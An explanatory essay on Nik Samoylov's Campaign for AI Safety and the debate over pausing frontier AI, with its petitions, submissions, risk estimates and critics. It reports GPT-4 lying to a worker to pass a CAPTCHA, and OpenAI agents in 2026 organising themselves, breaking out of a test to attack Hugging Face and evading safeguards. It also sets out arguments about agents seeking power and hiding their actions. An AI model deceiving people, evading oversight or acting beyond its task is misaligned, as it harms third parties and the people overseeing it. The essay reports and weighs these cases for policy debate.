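# Nik Samoylov's arguments for stopping frontier AI and their critics

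## Samoylov, the Campaign for AI Safety and the pause debate of 2023

Nik Samoylov founded the Campaign for AI Safety, a small Australian group that in 2023 called on governments to ban the development of more capable artificial intelligence. Samoylov signed its early newsletters, ran surveys to learn which warnings about AI people found convincing, and petitioned the Australian House of Representatives. The group's *Submission* (2023) to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry describes it as a not-for-profit association with members in Australia and other countries and no affiliation with any political group. The campaign joined a debate that ran through most of that year about whether to halt work on the most powerful AI systems, for how long and on whose authority.

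The debate was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In early 2023 the leading example was GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. Many participants expected such models to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. A pause is a temporary halt to developing frontier models. A moratorium is a legally enforced stop on developing AI beyond a set level, with no fixed end date unless its drafters state one.

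Supporters of each measure differed in what they feared. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Catastrophic risk is the broader chance of harm on the scale of a whole society, whether or not humanity survives. Samoylov's newsletters focused on threats to human survival, while the campaign's New South Wales submission put catastrophic risks first and gave cyberattacks and engineered viruses as examples. Evidence of catastrophic risk is easier to find, but it does not by itself establish a risk of extinction.

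### The calls for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. The signatories asked for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, but no leading company paused its training.

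Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, refused to sign the letter because it asked for too little. Within days, he argued in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide shutdown of large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He proposed a limit on training compute, the total computation used to train a model, which would be lowered over the years as training methods became more efficient. He wanted states to enforce the agreement, if necessary by bombing a data centre that broke it. Critics of later proposals for a halt have returned to that passage.

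At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit unconnected with Samoylov's group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI research, and the heads of companies building the systems, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The list of signatories was broad, but the statement proposed no measures, so a signatory could favour a ban, light regulation or simply more research.

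Samoylov's campaign took the extinction statement as an admission. Its New South Wales submission cites the signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to show that the industry shares the concern. When British prime minister Rishi Sunak promised to look into existential risk from AI, the Campaign for AI Safety congratulated the Center for AI Safety and the researcher David Krueger, and urged readers to go "all the way to a moratorium". Most of the statement's corporate signatories accepted the danger but did not accept a moratorium.

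### Where the campaign stood among them

The campaign's closest ally was PauseAI, a protest movement that the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023. It wanted governments to agree by treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers could build them safely and under democratic control.

| | What would stop | For how long | Who would act |
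|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | AI companies, or governments if companies refused |
| Yudkowsky in *TIME* | All large training runs | Indefinitely | Governments worldwide, by force if necessary |
| Center for AI Safety statement | Nothing specified | Not stated | Not stated |
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | Until developers can build them safely and under democratic control | Governments, by treaty |
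| Campaign for AI Safety | Development of general-purpose AI more capable than existing models | No end date given | Governments, by domestic law and by treaty |

The campaign's position on how long a pause should last was closer to Yudkowsky's than to the March letter's. It did not share his article's talk of military force, and it accepted the continued use of most existing AI. But it described its position loosely. The group held a competition for a moratorium treaty and, a few months later, paid for billboards in London that asked for a "pause on AI scaling", meaning a pause on making models more capable by training them with more computing power. A reader of the billboards could reasonably have thought the group wanted something like the six-month pause in the March letter.

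The campaign also disagreed with people who hoped that ordinary regulation would be enough. In its September 2023 newsletter, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reviewed that month's new proposals, including a Californian bill from Senator Scott Wiener and a framework from the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that would require developers to have a licence to train advanced AI. The campaign welcomed the proposals as a profound shift in only six months, but said that none of them met its main criterion of preventing or delaying the development of superintelligent AI.

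### What the campaign did

PauseAI organised protests in Melbourne, London and The Hague between June and August, and in several countries on 21 October. The campaign advertised these protests to its readers, but its own work was mostly paid advertising, opinion research and law.

The Campaign for AI Safety had very little money for this. In an undated newsletter from early in the year, it reported a balance of $2,073.24, and Samoylov remarked that running the campaign cost more than that every week. In the same newsletter, it invited readers to a new Slack group called "AGI Moratorium HQ", which had more than 160 members. The group seems to have served a wider circle of activists, so its membership is a poor guide to the size of the association. When the financial year ended on 30 June 2023, the campaign had 37.33 Australian dollars in the bank. It offered the full accounts only to paying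 members.

The first advertisements were experiments. A radio spot ran on two stations in Cairns, a city in northern Queensland, and Samoylov asked subscribers for their opinions. He had already noticed that listeners who tuned in halfway through could not tell what the spot was about, so it needed to mention AI several times. The campaign also tested billboard designs in surveys, and around the start of June it put up new billboards in San Francisco, where OpenAI and several of its rivals are based. A volunteer supplied the wording and design. The London billboards followed in October, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The campaign called that effort small-scale and noted that another group, ControlAI, was doing more in the city.

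Some people who shared Samoylov's fears doubted that anyone should be advertising at all. A supporter reposted the early newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk debate strategy, and declared that the question of whether to do mass outreach was over because outreach was already happening. Another member objected that policy and advocacy are complicated, and that there was a decent chance people would accidentally do significant harm to future efforts. This member had spoken to Samoylov and praised some of the campaign's work, especially its message testing. A third replied that the world had perhaps a few months to secure a pause if it wanted a 90 per cent chance of survival, and that too much analysis could be lethal.

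The disagreement was about how soon dangerous systems would arrive. If they were many years off, a clumsy campaign could waste goodwill that later, better-prepared advocates would need, but if they were only months off, there would be no later campaign to protect. No pause came within those few months. That does not refute an estimate of the odds of survival, but it makes the cautious commenter's question about the campaign's long-term effects the more useful one.

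The campaign's most original project was a competition in which law students drafted a treaty for a moratorium on large-scale research into AI capabilities. Most calls for a global halt in 2023 did not include a draft legal text. The campaign recruited six academics and practising lawyers from Australia and Nigeria to judge the entries, and promoted the contest on Instagram and through the newsletter of the *Harvard Crimson*, the student newspaper. Entries had closed by early August. A team of three won, and the campaign published the submissions online and waived copyright so that anyone could reuse them. It also responded to government consultations in several countries, with volunteers doing much of the writing.

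### The two petitions

Samoylov's petition to the Australian House of Representatives, EN5163, had 53 signatures in late June, when Samoylov (2023), in *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*, described it as gaining momentum. That was a tiny number for a cause that claims majority support, but a respectable one for a House petition. Of 47 petitions that the House's Petitions Committee presented on one day that November, 36 had fewer than 53 signatures, and the median was 24. Petitions with an organised local following drew far more signatures, such as the 11,291 for a moratorium on offshore wind turbines near Illawarra, south of Sydney.

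The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported in August that the House had received the petition on 31 July and referred it to Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, who had 90 days to respond. The deadline was therefore 29 October. Hansard (2023) for 13 November lists 67 ministerial responses that the committee had received on 18 October, none of them to EN5163. Hansard (2023) for 27 November lists further responses, received on 15 November, including replies to petitions with numbers on either side of EN5163 but none to Samoylov's. The minister seems to have missed the deadline, and no reply is known, but he may have replied in September or the first half of October, or after the deadline, in 2024.

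Greg Colbourn, an activist, started the British petition, which the campaign promoted repeatedly in its newsletters. In *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology*, Colbourn (2023) asked the government to seek a worldwide moratorium until research had caught up on safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. His proposal included a condition for ending the halt, which the Australian campaign's own demands lacked. The petition had 38 signatures at the beginning of August, 48 in late October and 145 when it closed on 28 December. The British government responds to petitions at 10,000 signatures, so this one received no official response.

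### After 2023

The campaign's public activity appears to end in late October 2023. In its last known newsletter, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) asked for donations towards the London billboards and said that it was updating its main policy document. It also replied to a critical account of the group published the week before by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and the media. The campaign accused Weiss-Blatt of cherry-picking screenshots from its website to fit a contrived story, and thanked the critic for the publicity. No later newsletter, petition or submission is known, nor is any notice that the association closed.

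Others in Australia took up the cause. PauseAI's (2026) list of its Australian branch's activities does not mention Samoylov's campaign. Its only entry for 2023 is a protest at a Melbourne event where Altman spoke, and the next entry is from February 2025. In September 2025 the branch ran a petition of its own, asking the House to require independent safety evaluations of all future frontier AI systems and to press for an international treaty to pause their development. It collected 168 signatures in 30 days. This time a minister did reply, in December, but declined to commit to either request and pointed instead to testing, safeguards and commitments that AI companies adopt voluntarily. Samoylov's campaign had argued two years earlier that such measures would not be enough.

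### The case in three claims

Weiss-Blatt was unusual in writing about the campaign directly. Few critics answered Samoylov by name, and most of the objections relevant to the campaign's case were aimed at the March letter, Yudkowsky or the idea of a pause in general. Separating the case into the claims it depends on helps show which objections apply.

1. More capable AI poses a grave danger to society and perhaps to human survival, and the companies developing it will not contain that danger through their own safeguards.
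2. The right remedy is a legal stop: governments should prohibit the development of general-purpose AI more capable than what already exists, at home and by treaty.
3. The public supports such a stop.

The second claim depends on the first, because a ban on a promising technology makes little sense unless the danger is serious and nobody else will deal with it. But a person can fully accept the first claim and still believe that a ban would fail or would hand the lead to less careful developers. The third claim concerns public support, which is not evidence that AI is dangerous or that a ban would work. However, no parliament is likely to pass a ban without public support, and the campaign spent much of its small budget trying to measure and build it.

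## Is the danger grave, and are companies' own safeguards inadequate?

The campaign gave its fullest account of the danger in October 2023, in its submission to the New South Wales inquiry. There the Campaign for AI Safety relied on four premises:

1. AI capabilities are growing at an unprecedented rate.
2. Developers do not understand the inner workings of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.
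3. Developers have yet to demonstrate dependably that their models are safe and controllable.
4. Companies racing to build more advanced AI have little private incentive to put safety first.

The premises depend on each other. Engineers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, rather than by writing the rules it follows. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers everything the finished model will do, so developers rely on testing, which covers only the situations testers think to try. Rapid progress leaves less time for tests, and competition discourages developers from delaying a model to run more. The campaign added that people can copy a dangerous system once it exists, so it is safer never to create one.

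### The evidence from 2023

Most of the campaign's evidence was about people using AI to do harm. On cyberattacks, it pointed to WormGPT, a tool for fraudulent emails, and to a team of security professionals who used ChatGPT to help win a hacking contest. On deception, it cited AI-generated video in pro-China propaganda and a test in which GPT-4 lied to a person. On biological and chemical weapons, it cited a classroom experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a 2022 study in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to design toxic molecules. The campaign also feared malfunctions, such as a faulty model causing people to lose control of dams, electricity or air traffic.

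The GPT-4 test that the campaign describes did take place. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, examined the model before its release. According to OpenAI's published documentation, GPT-4 asked a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. But the campaign left out the centre's finding, recorded in the same documentation, that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown on its own.

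The campaign relied on a news report about the MIT experiment, and its summary went further than the original paper by Emily Soice and colleagues, saying that non-experts could use chatbots to "identify, acquire and release" dangerous viruses. In the experiment, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named four possible pandemic pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them. The students made nothing in a laboratory, and there was no comparison group using an ordinary search engine. The experiment showed that chatbots would provide worrying information, but it did not show how much closer that information brought a novice to a working weapon.

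The campaign's proposed ban on more capable general-purpose AI would also not cover the drug-discovery system, which was a specialised tool. The campaign considered the AI of 2023 to be at an "optimal level", with manageable risks. Its examples came from systems it was mostly content to leave in use, so they support a halt only if later systems turn out much more dangerous.

### From misuse to extinction

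Samoylov's newsletters warned of human extinction, a conclusion that requires several more premises. If the cause were misuse, somebody would have to want a weapon that could kill everyone, AI would have to help with the practical work as well as the background reading, and the weapon would have to reach even isolated populations. If the cause were loss of control, AI systems would have to surpass people at the activities that give power over events, pursue goals their developers did not intend, and overcome every attempt to correct or stop them. Even then, they might leave people alive but powerless.

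Many critics in 2023 thought this kind of speculation was itself harmful. They were responding to the Future of Life Institute's letter, not to Samoylov, but their objection applies to any campaign about extinction. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) agreed that misinformation, safety and effects on work were serious problems, but complained that the letter focused on a futuristic version of each. For instance, it warned of machines flooding the world with propaganda, when the harm already under way came from people trusting careless output. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41. They also accused the signatories of exaggerating what AI could do and so flattering the companies they meant to criticise.

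The letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, disowned the letter. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of the research institute DAIR, they argued that the harms of AI were already present and resulted from the acts of people and corporations. They singled out the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", synthetic media and the concentration of power, as PC Gamer reported in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In Fox Business's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whom the letter cited, said that AI could worsen existing dangers, such as nuclear war, without reaching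 human-level intelligence.

These critics combined an objection about priorities with one about facts. The first is weak against the campaign, because its submission also covered privacy breaches, biased decisions, deepfake bullying and lost jobs, and because present harms do not make future ones less likely. The objection about facts matters more, because if AI is much less capable than its makers claim, the danger of losing control of it is remote.

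Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed their emphasis. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting as independent agents. By November 2026 they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now mainly dispute how quickly those improvements will transform society. They argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace, however clever the models become. A new drug, for example, still has to go through clinical trials. They think some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake as its chief executives in expecting superintelligence to overcome such obstacles. They want society to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to withstand attacks and accidents, instead of relying mainly on making the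 models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them.

This objection is better than the one from 2023 because it does not depend on AI being weak. It works best for lawful uses, where an AI product needs approval from regulators, customers and professional bodies. An AI system that breaks into computers needs no such approval, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is little protection against it. Good defences could still stop it, which is why resilience matters.

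Christiano's argument leads to the opposite conclusion. He joined the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He expects that AI may fully automate AI research within several months to several years. Better models would then do better research, producing still better models. Six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

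Developers train AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, by rewarding them for high scores. Christiano's second step is to argue that this can teach agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done when doing so raises the score. If companies build superintelligence without better methods of alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

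The disagreement between Christiano and Kapoor's group depends largely on whether AI can take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously, but report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers produced by frontier agents. They also see a growing gap between performance on tasks with checkable answers and performance on open-ended ones. Their results cover models available by mid-2026, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Christiano calls his forecast extremely uncertain.

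### Estimates of the risk

Experts' estimates are often quoted as if they measured the same thing, but they differ in outcome and period.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
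| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | Extinction | Not stated | 10% is "not unreasonable" |

The summit figures come from 59 people who agreed to publish their answers. The organisers had invited leaders in AI safety and the study of existential risk, most of whom had entered the field because they already thought the danger was high. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a particular outlook. Even in this group, answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, and one respondent put extinction alone below 10 per cent. An earlier forecasting tournament mixed specialists with people who had good forecasting records. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 per cent of its estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

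Christiano had been worried about AI for years, although Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), which reported Hinton's remark, presented him as a long-standing believer that AI would develop gradually and safely. In an interview covered by Fortune (2023), he spoke of perhaps a 50-50 chance of catastrophe soon after AI reaches human level. His new figures are lower because they cover short periods in which AI may not reach that level, so they do not show that he has become less worried.

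None of these estimates comes from a reliable model, as Christiano says of his own. They do show that some of the best-informed people consider the danger serious. A government need not accept the median estimate to act, because even a 1 per cent chance of losing control of AI would justify expensive precautions. It would still need separate evidence about which precautions work.

### What companies promised

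The campaign doubted that companies would take those precautions unprompted. In its October submission, it warned public servants about "safety washing", or empty claims of safety, and urged them to demand substantial evidence. It had given another reason for distrust in a July submission on copyright. OpenAI's charter promised that advanced AI would benefit all of humanity, yet AI companies were not paying most of the artists and writers whose work they used for training. *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) argued that this disconnect should make people suspicious of the companies' real motives.

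That inference is weak, because a company can underpay writers and still try hard to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy the company too. The same submission's argument about secrecy is better. Companies did not publish lists of their training data, so outside researchers struggled to establish whether a model had developed a dangerous ability or was repeating text from that data. The public therefore had to trust the companies on a safety question that others could have checked.

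Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, and Akash Wasil made a fuller argument in their paper *Taking control*, also in October 2023. They called voluntary commitments an insufficient and inappropriate response to extinction risk. They argued that before building a model, developers should have to present positive evidence that it keeps the risk below an acceptable level. Under voluntary safety measures, the company chooses the tests, judges the results and decides how much danger the rest of the world will bear.

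Some safety researchers preferred responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company tests its models for specified dangerous capabilities as it develops them. If a result exceeds a set threshold, the company must have matching safeguards in place, such as stronger protection against theft of the model, or pause until it does. Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023, with stricter requirements at each higher "AI Safety Level".

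Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) gave pause advocates the clear condition for stopping and restarting that they had lacked. He welcomed campaigns for stronger measures but urged campaigners to ask for good RSPs, first from companies and then from governments. Commenters replied that the policies' tests could find only the dangers that somebody had anticipated. Hubinger conceded in part, writing that researchers could already test what a model was capable of but did not yet know how to test whether it was safe. Another commenter feared that policies might look adequate to governments when they were not, and Hubinger shared that worry.

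Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had helped to promote the policies. He disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if companies developed sufficiently advanced AI soon and on the current path. He said that the world would pause at once if it were up to him. He backed conditional commitments as a compromise, because people who thought the danger was remote could also agree to stop if specified warning signs appeared.

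Neither Karnofsky nor Christiano thought such commitments were enough. Karnofsky wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano also denied that voluntary policies could replace regulation. These prominent defenders of scaling policies largely agreed with Samoylov's campaign that companies' own safeguards were inadequate, but disagreed with it about what to ask for first.

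Anthropic's later revisions to its policy support the campaign's fourth premise. In the first version, the company wrote that other developers' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The second version, from 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed a danger threshold or was about to, because the extra risk from its own models would then be small. In the third, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop on its own, arguing that this would help nobody while competitors carried on. Karnofsky had already said in an interview, quoted by a commenter under Hubinger's post, that the policies were never meant as a promise to pause regardless of what others did, but this is hard to reconcile with the first version.

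Each revision may have been reasonable for a single company. But if every developer reasons that its own contribution to the danger is small, none stops. The policies still have some value because they commit companies to tests and security measures they might otherwise skip, but they no longer include the pause that made them attractive to Hubinger in 2023.

### The events of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a difficult cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another and organised themselves into a hierarchy, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, helped reconstruct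 the incident. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of them called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

The campaign did not have this kind of evidence in 2023. The agents left the environment OpenAI had built for them and attacked a real company while trying to beat a test. This supports the premises that developers cannot reliably control their systems and that training for high scores can produce harmful behaviour. The incident does not show that such agents could defeat a determined effort to shut them down, which the extinction argument also requires.

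OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A leading developer can therefore stop some work voluntarily, at least after a serious failure. But US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote in a letter to Sam Altman that the agents had tried to evade safeguards more extensively than OpenAI first disclosed. He also cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

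People inside the industry now make the campaign's argument too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Hubinger, who defends scaling policies, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent that same month, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

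State laws now require some safeguards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Scott Wiener wrote the law, and the campaign had supported his 2023 proposal for similar disclosures. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day will require annual independent audits from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to do so.

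These laws address part of the campaign's complaint about secrecy, and the Illinois audits will give outsiders a regular check on what companies report. But the laws leave companies to write their own safety frameworks, and none sets a capability level at which development must stop.

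## What the campaign wanted banned, and whether a stop would work

A legal stop needs a limit on what developers may build and a way to catch those who exceed it. In its October 2023 submission to the New South Wales inquiry, the Campaign for AI Safety proposed two limits. One would prohibit anyone in the state from developing general-purpose AI more powerful than GPT-4. The other would stop the state government from using any model trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps counted to measure training compute. The limit on government use was much stricter, since GPT-4 probably took about 200 times that much computation to train.

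### The ban on development

To enforce the development ban, the state would monitor electricity use in data centres, because training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would have to check their customers' identities and report on those customers' computing. Violators would face fines set as a percentage of worldwide turnover, and the campaign suggested criminal penalties for employees and directors as well as for companies.

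A large training run is hard to hide. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On 25,000 of the Nvidia A100 chips common at the time, a run of that size would take about two and a half months and draw roughly 20 megawatts, including cooling. Electricity records would reveal the load, but inspectors would need the cloud companies' reports to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

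The campaign gave no test for "more powerful than GPT-4" and no compute figure for the development ban. A developer can measure a model's abilities only after training it, by which time any offence would already be complete. With a compute threshold, meaning an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, the developer would know in advance whether the ban covered a model. The campaign proposed such a threshold, but only for government use.

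### The limit on government use

As its benchmark for public bodies the campaign picked GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It gave 10²³ FLOP as the approximate training compute of the largest version. Researchers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

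6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

GPT-3 is therefore at about three times the limit the campaign set to match it. The same formula gives figures for two models Meta released in 2023.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | Just under |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3 times over |
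| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8 times over |
| GPT-4 | Not published | Not published | About 2 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's estimate) | 200 times over |

This error is small compared with the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but in a law it would determine which products a department could buy. The campaign told the inquiry that the limit would not disrupt business because most AI technologies fell below it, "including most-used APIs from OpenAI", the services that let other companies' software use OpenAI's models. In October 2023 the most popular of these ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had not published the training compute for GPT-3.5 either, but it was a successor to GPT-3, and the campaign was almost certainly wrong about both models.

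A second rule in the submission would have excluded GPT-4 anyway. The campaign wanted to bar public bodies from using AI that showed signs of deception, and its own example was GPT-4 lying to a hired worker. Yet the submission ends with proposed guidelines for public servants who use ChatGPT, which the rule, read literally, would prohibit.

### Why stop at GPT-4?

The campaign wants to ban the creation of stronger models, and not just their misuse, mainly because models can be copied. This worry is plainly justified for models such as Llama 2, which Meta let people download, because no regulator could find and delete every copy. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it unless someone has stolen it, so for such models the copying argument supports strict security at least as well as a ban. But security against outsiders does not stop a model from causing harm from inside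 the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

The campaign's other reason was that AI was already at its "optimal level", which assumes that its benefits had reached their maximum. Later models have disproved this by doing work that GPT-4 could not. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how a model and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. HAWK's designers withdrew it before anybody had deployed it. In November OpenAI released an AI-written solution to a central problem in linear programming, a branch of mathematics that companies use for scheduling and logistics. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in the field, calls the problem one of the two big open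 problems in optimisation.

The wider economic gains are less clear. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". A ban on general-purpose models would also still allow specialised ones, including drug-discovery systems. The risks have grown too, since attackers can use a model that finds flaws in a signature scheme. A stop in 2023 would have meant losing some real benefits, and whether it would have been worthwhile depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

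### Copyright as a brake

In July 2023, three months before its main submission, the Campaign for AI Safety suggested a less direct way to slow companies down. In a submission on copyright, it asked Australian parliaments to make developers obtain specific consent from the owners of the works they trained on. A ticked box on a website's registration form would not be enough. Under its proposal, developers could not rely on "fair use", an exception that permits some copying without consent. They also could not avoid the rule by training on text from another model that had learned from copyrighted works. The campaign expected these changes to take "some time and regrouping", which would slow the race between AI companies.

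Negotiating with millions of authors would take time, but the length of the delay would depend on who owned a model's training data, regardless of how dangerous the model was. A company could lawfully build a very dangerous model from licensed text. The richest developers could also best afford the licences, although the campaign hoped that copyright would reduce their power. Anthropic's experience in the United States suggests how a large company might respond. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026), and went on releasing stronger models.

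### A state ban and a global aim

The campaign admitted that its development ban would have "minimal" impact in New South Wales, because companies did nearly all such work overseas, where they had the chips and the skilled staff. The state would therefore have given up little, but the ban would not have slowed any leading company. It could have set an example for larger countries and, if the United States and Britain had also banned frontier development, kept companies from moving to Sydney.

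The submission's rules on selling AI had more reach, because Google, Meta and Microsoft all had customers in the state. The campaign wanted developers to disclose their training data and safety test results before supplying highly advanced systems there. If other countries began to license AI developers, New South Wales would accept such systems only from licensed developers. People harmed by an AI product could sue the laboratory that trained the model as well as the business that used it. These measures would give companies a reason to be careful wherever they worked, though a company could instead withdraw from the state, a fairly small market.

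The inquiry did not take up the ban. At the first hearing, on 8 March 2024, Stefan Hajkowicz of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, told the committee that there was "no turning off this AI technology development pathway". He was answering a member's question about whether AI might eliminate small graphic design companies, not responding to the campaign, according to the NSW Legislative Council's *Report on Proceedings Before Portfolio Committee No. 1* (2024). He did agree with the campaign that Australia mostly used AI built elsewhere. There is no known oral evidence from Samoylov or anyone else in the campaign. In its report that July, the committee recommended reviewing gaps in existing law and appointing a chief AI officer for the state.

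### Would a pause backfire?

If one state can do so little, the case for a stop depends on whether it would work across the countries that build frontier AI. The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on this in September 2023. According to the announcement, *Debate series*, David Manheim would explain how a pause might work and Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, would set out its risks. They debated a pause in general, but most of their arguments apply to the campaign's proposal.

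Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, asked readers to judge the pause governments would probably adopt rather than an ideal one. Any country that stayed out could gain enormous economic and military advantages, so Belrose expected a pause to cover only some Western countries. The researchers who cared least about safety would then work for laboratories elsewhere, perhaps remotely, and governments outside the pause would invest more in the hope of overtaking the paused countries. The paused countries would have to resume development once their rivals caught up.

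Manheim's answer was to make the pause international from the start. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, endorsed this call for "a multilateral agreement centered on countries and international corporations", and shared Manheim's view that governments could not delay. The campaign wanted a treaty too, so an objection to a purely Western pause does not defeat its whole proposal. Belrose doubted that every important government would sign. States did agree to ban chemical weapons, but Belrose expected advanced AI to be far more useful to an army. A government that feared losing control of AI would have less reason to cheat, but Belrose thought it unlikely that all of them could be persuaded of that risk, especially if dangerous systems were only three to ten years away.

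Belrose also warned of a compute overhang, meaning computing power that builds up unused during a pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in a ten-year pause and 256-fold in a twenty-year one. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could train much stronger models almost immediately, and researchers would have little time to find and correct faults.

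The ten-year figure is less alarming when compared with normal growth. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used for frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year, mostly because companies spent more. A 16-fold jump would equal about two years of that growth. It would still be dangerous if it happened overnight, and companies might also have saved up money and better algorithms. Governments could raise the limit gradually, though Belrose doubted that politicians would keep to a careful schedule. Governments could also restrict chip production, which most proposals in 2023 did not include.

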